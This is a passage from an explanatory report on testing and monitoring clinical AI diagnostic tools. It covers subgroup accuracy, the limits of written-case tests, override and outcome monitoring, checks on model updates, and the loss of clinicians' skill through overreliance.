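Tools can also be less accurate for some patients. Imagine a mole classifier that is right for 85% of photographs of light skin and 60% of photographs of dark skin. If the effects from the mole experiment applied to both, the classifier with text would raise lay people's accuracy by about 8 points on light skin and lower it slightly on dark skin. An overall result would hide this difference, especially if most photographs showed light skin.

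Dividing the data makes every estimate less certain. If the hospital splits 350 relevant judgements evenly among four groups of patients, a keeping rate of 70% in one group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The hospital should decide in advance which groups matter most and collect extra cases for them. Otherwise it will have many comparisons, and some will look alarming or reassuring by chance.

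### What written cases cannot show

Doctors may catch more or fewer errors on a ward than in a test, where they answer from a tidy summary. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again, order a scan, ask a colleague or wait an hour, and these steps might reveal an error she would have accepted in the test. But she may also be tired or busy with other patients, and miss something she would otherwise have noticed.

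A test that records only whether a clinician accepts or rejects an AI's advice simplifies how she uses it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this approach comes from studies in which an AI gives a single label. A language model may give a diagnosis, three tests and a drug in one answer. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive-care clinicians accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or put off acting. A test can capture some of this by recording the clinician's next step in care as well as the diagnosis.

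A better answer does not necessarily mean that a patient recovers sooner, because the patient may get the same treatment under either diagnosis, or the right treatment may be unavailable. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 121 of the 140 studies reported positive findings, but most measured short-term results such as accuracy or time. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four used patients' outcomes in real care. In the later Kenyan trial of Penda's assistant, better-rated plans did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

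A trial that compared patients' outcomes with and without explanations would have to be very large. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome and explanations cut that to 1.6%, detecting the difference would take about 17,000 patients in each group, whereas the Kenyan trial followed 9,691 in total.

Researchers can give doctors wrong advice about written cases, which would be unacceptable with real patients. Written cases are therefore a reasonable way to reject a harmful explanation before release. After an explanation passes, the hospital has to keep checking it in use.

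### Monitoring after release

Published research offers little guidance on this. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only six proposed continued monitoring to detect a fall in performance, and another six proposed recording when and how AI influenced a decision.

**Overrides.** Software can count how often doctors reject its advice, but the count is hard to interpret. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, an override rate of 10% could mean that doctors catch every error, or that they reject only correct advice and follow all the wrong advice. To tell these apart, the hospital can have specialists judge a random sample of followed and overridden cases each month without seeing the tool's advice. If doctors have to enter a first judgement, the same sample also gives rough estimates of the correction and keeping rates in real care.

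**Outcomes.** When doctors follow a tool's advice, hospital records tend to make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose the emergency doctor accepts the tool's diagnosis of pneumonia for the man with a clot, prescribes antibiotics and sends him home. If the man then goes to another hospital, the first hospital's records will still list pneumonia, and the tool will appear to have been right. The hospital should look for return visits, later changes of diagnosis and deaths, using other hospitals' records where it can. It should also check patients whom the tool classed as low risk, because their doctors will have ordered few tests that could prove the tool wrong.

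**Model updates.** A supplier may replace the underlying language model several times a year. Before each update, the hospital should run its stored cases through the new version and compare the answers with the old ones case by case, because new mistakes can appear even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, but 60 of the new version's errors are in cases the old one got right. Doctors who have learned where the old version fails wouldn't know to check those 60 cases. If the explanations have changed noticeably, the hospital should also repeat the test with readers and the check on what the explanations disclose. The supplier's contract has to require notice of updates, and the supplier shouldn't have the stored cases, since it could train the model on them.

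Doctors who rely on a tool for years may get worse at diagnosing without it. In their review, Strong and colleagues found that few studies raised this possibility and none had tested it systematically by following clinicians over time. One interview study in intensive care suggested that more automation could make clinicians less able to notice and respond to errors. The reviewers recommend that tools encourage clinicians to reason for themselves before they see any advice.

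A hospital could track the accuracy of doctors' first judgements from month to month. But doctors who know that advice is coming may put less effort into them, so a decline wouldn't prove that they had lost skill. A better check is a short session once or twice a year in which doctors diagnose new cases and get no advice afterwards. The hospital needs to compare the results with scores from before the tool arrived, and ideally with those of colleagues who don't use it, because the new cases may be harder. If users' scores fall further than their colleagues', the hospital can add regular practice without the tool and show the tool's diagnosis only after the doctor has entered her own.
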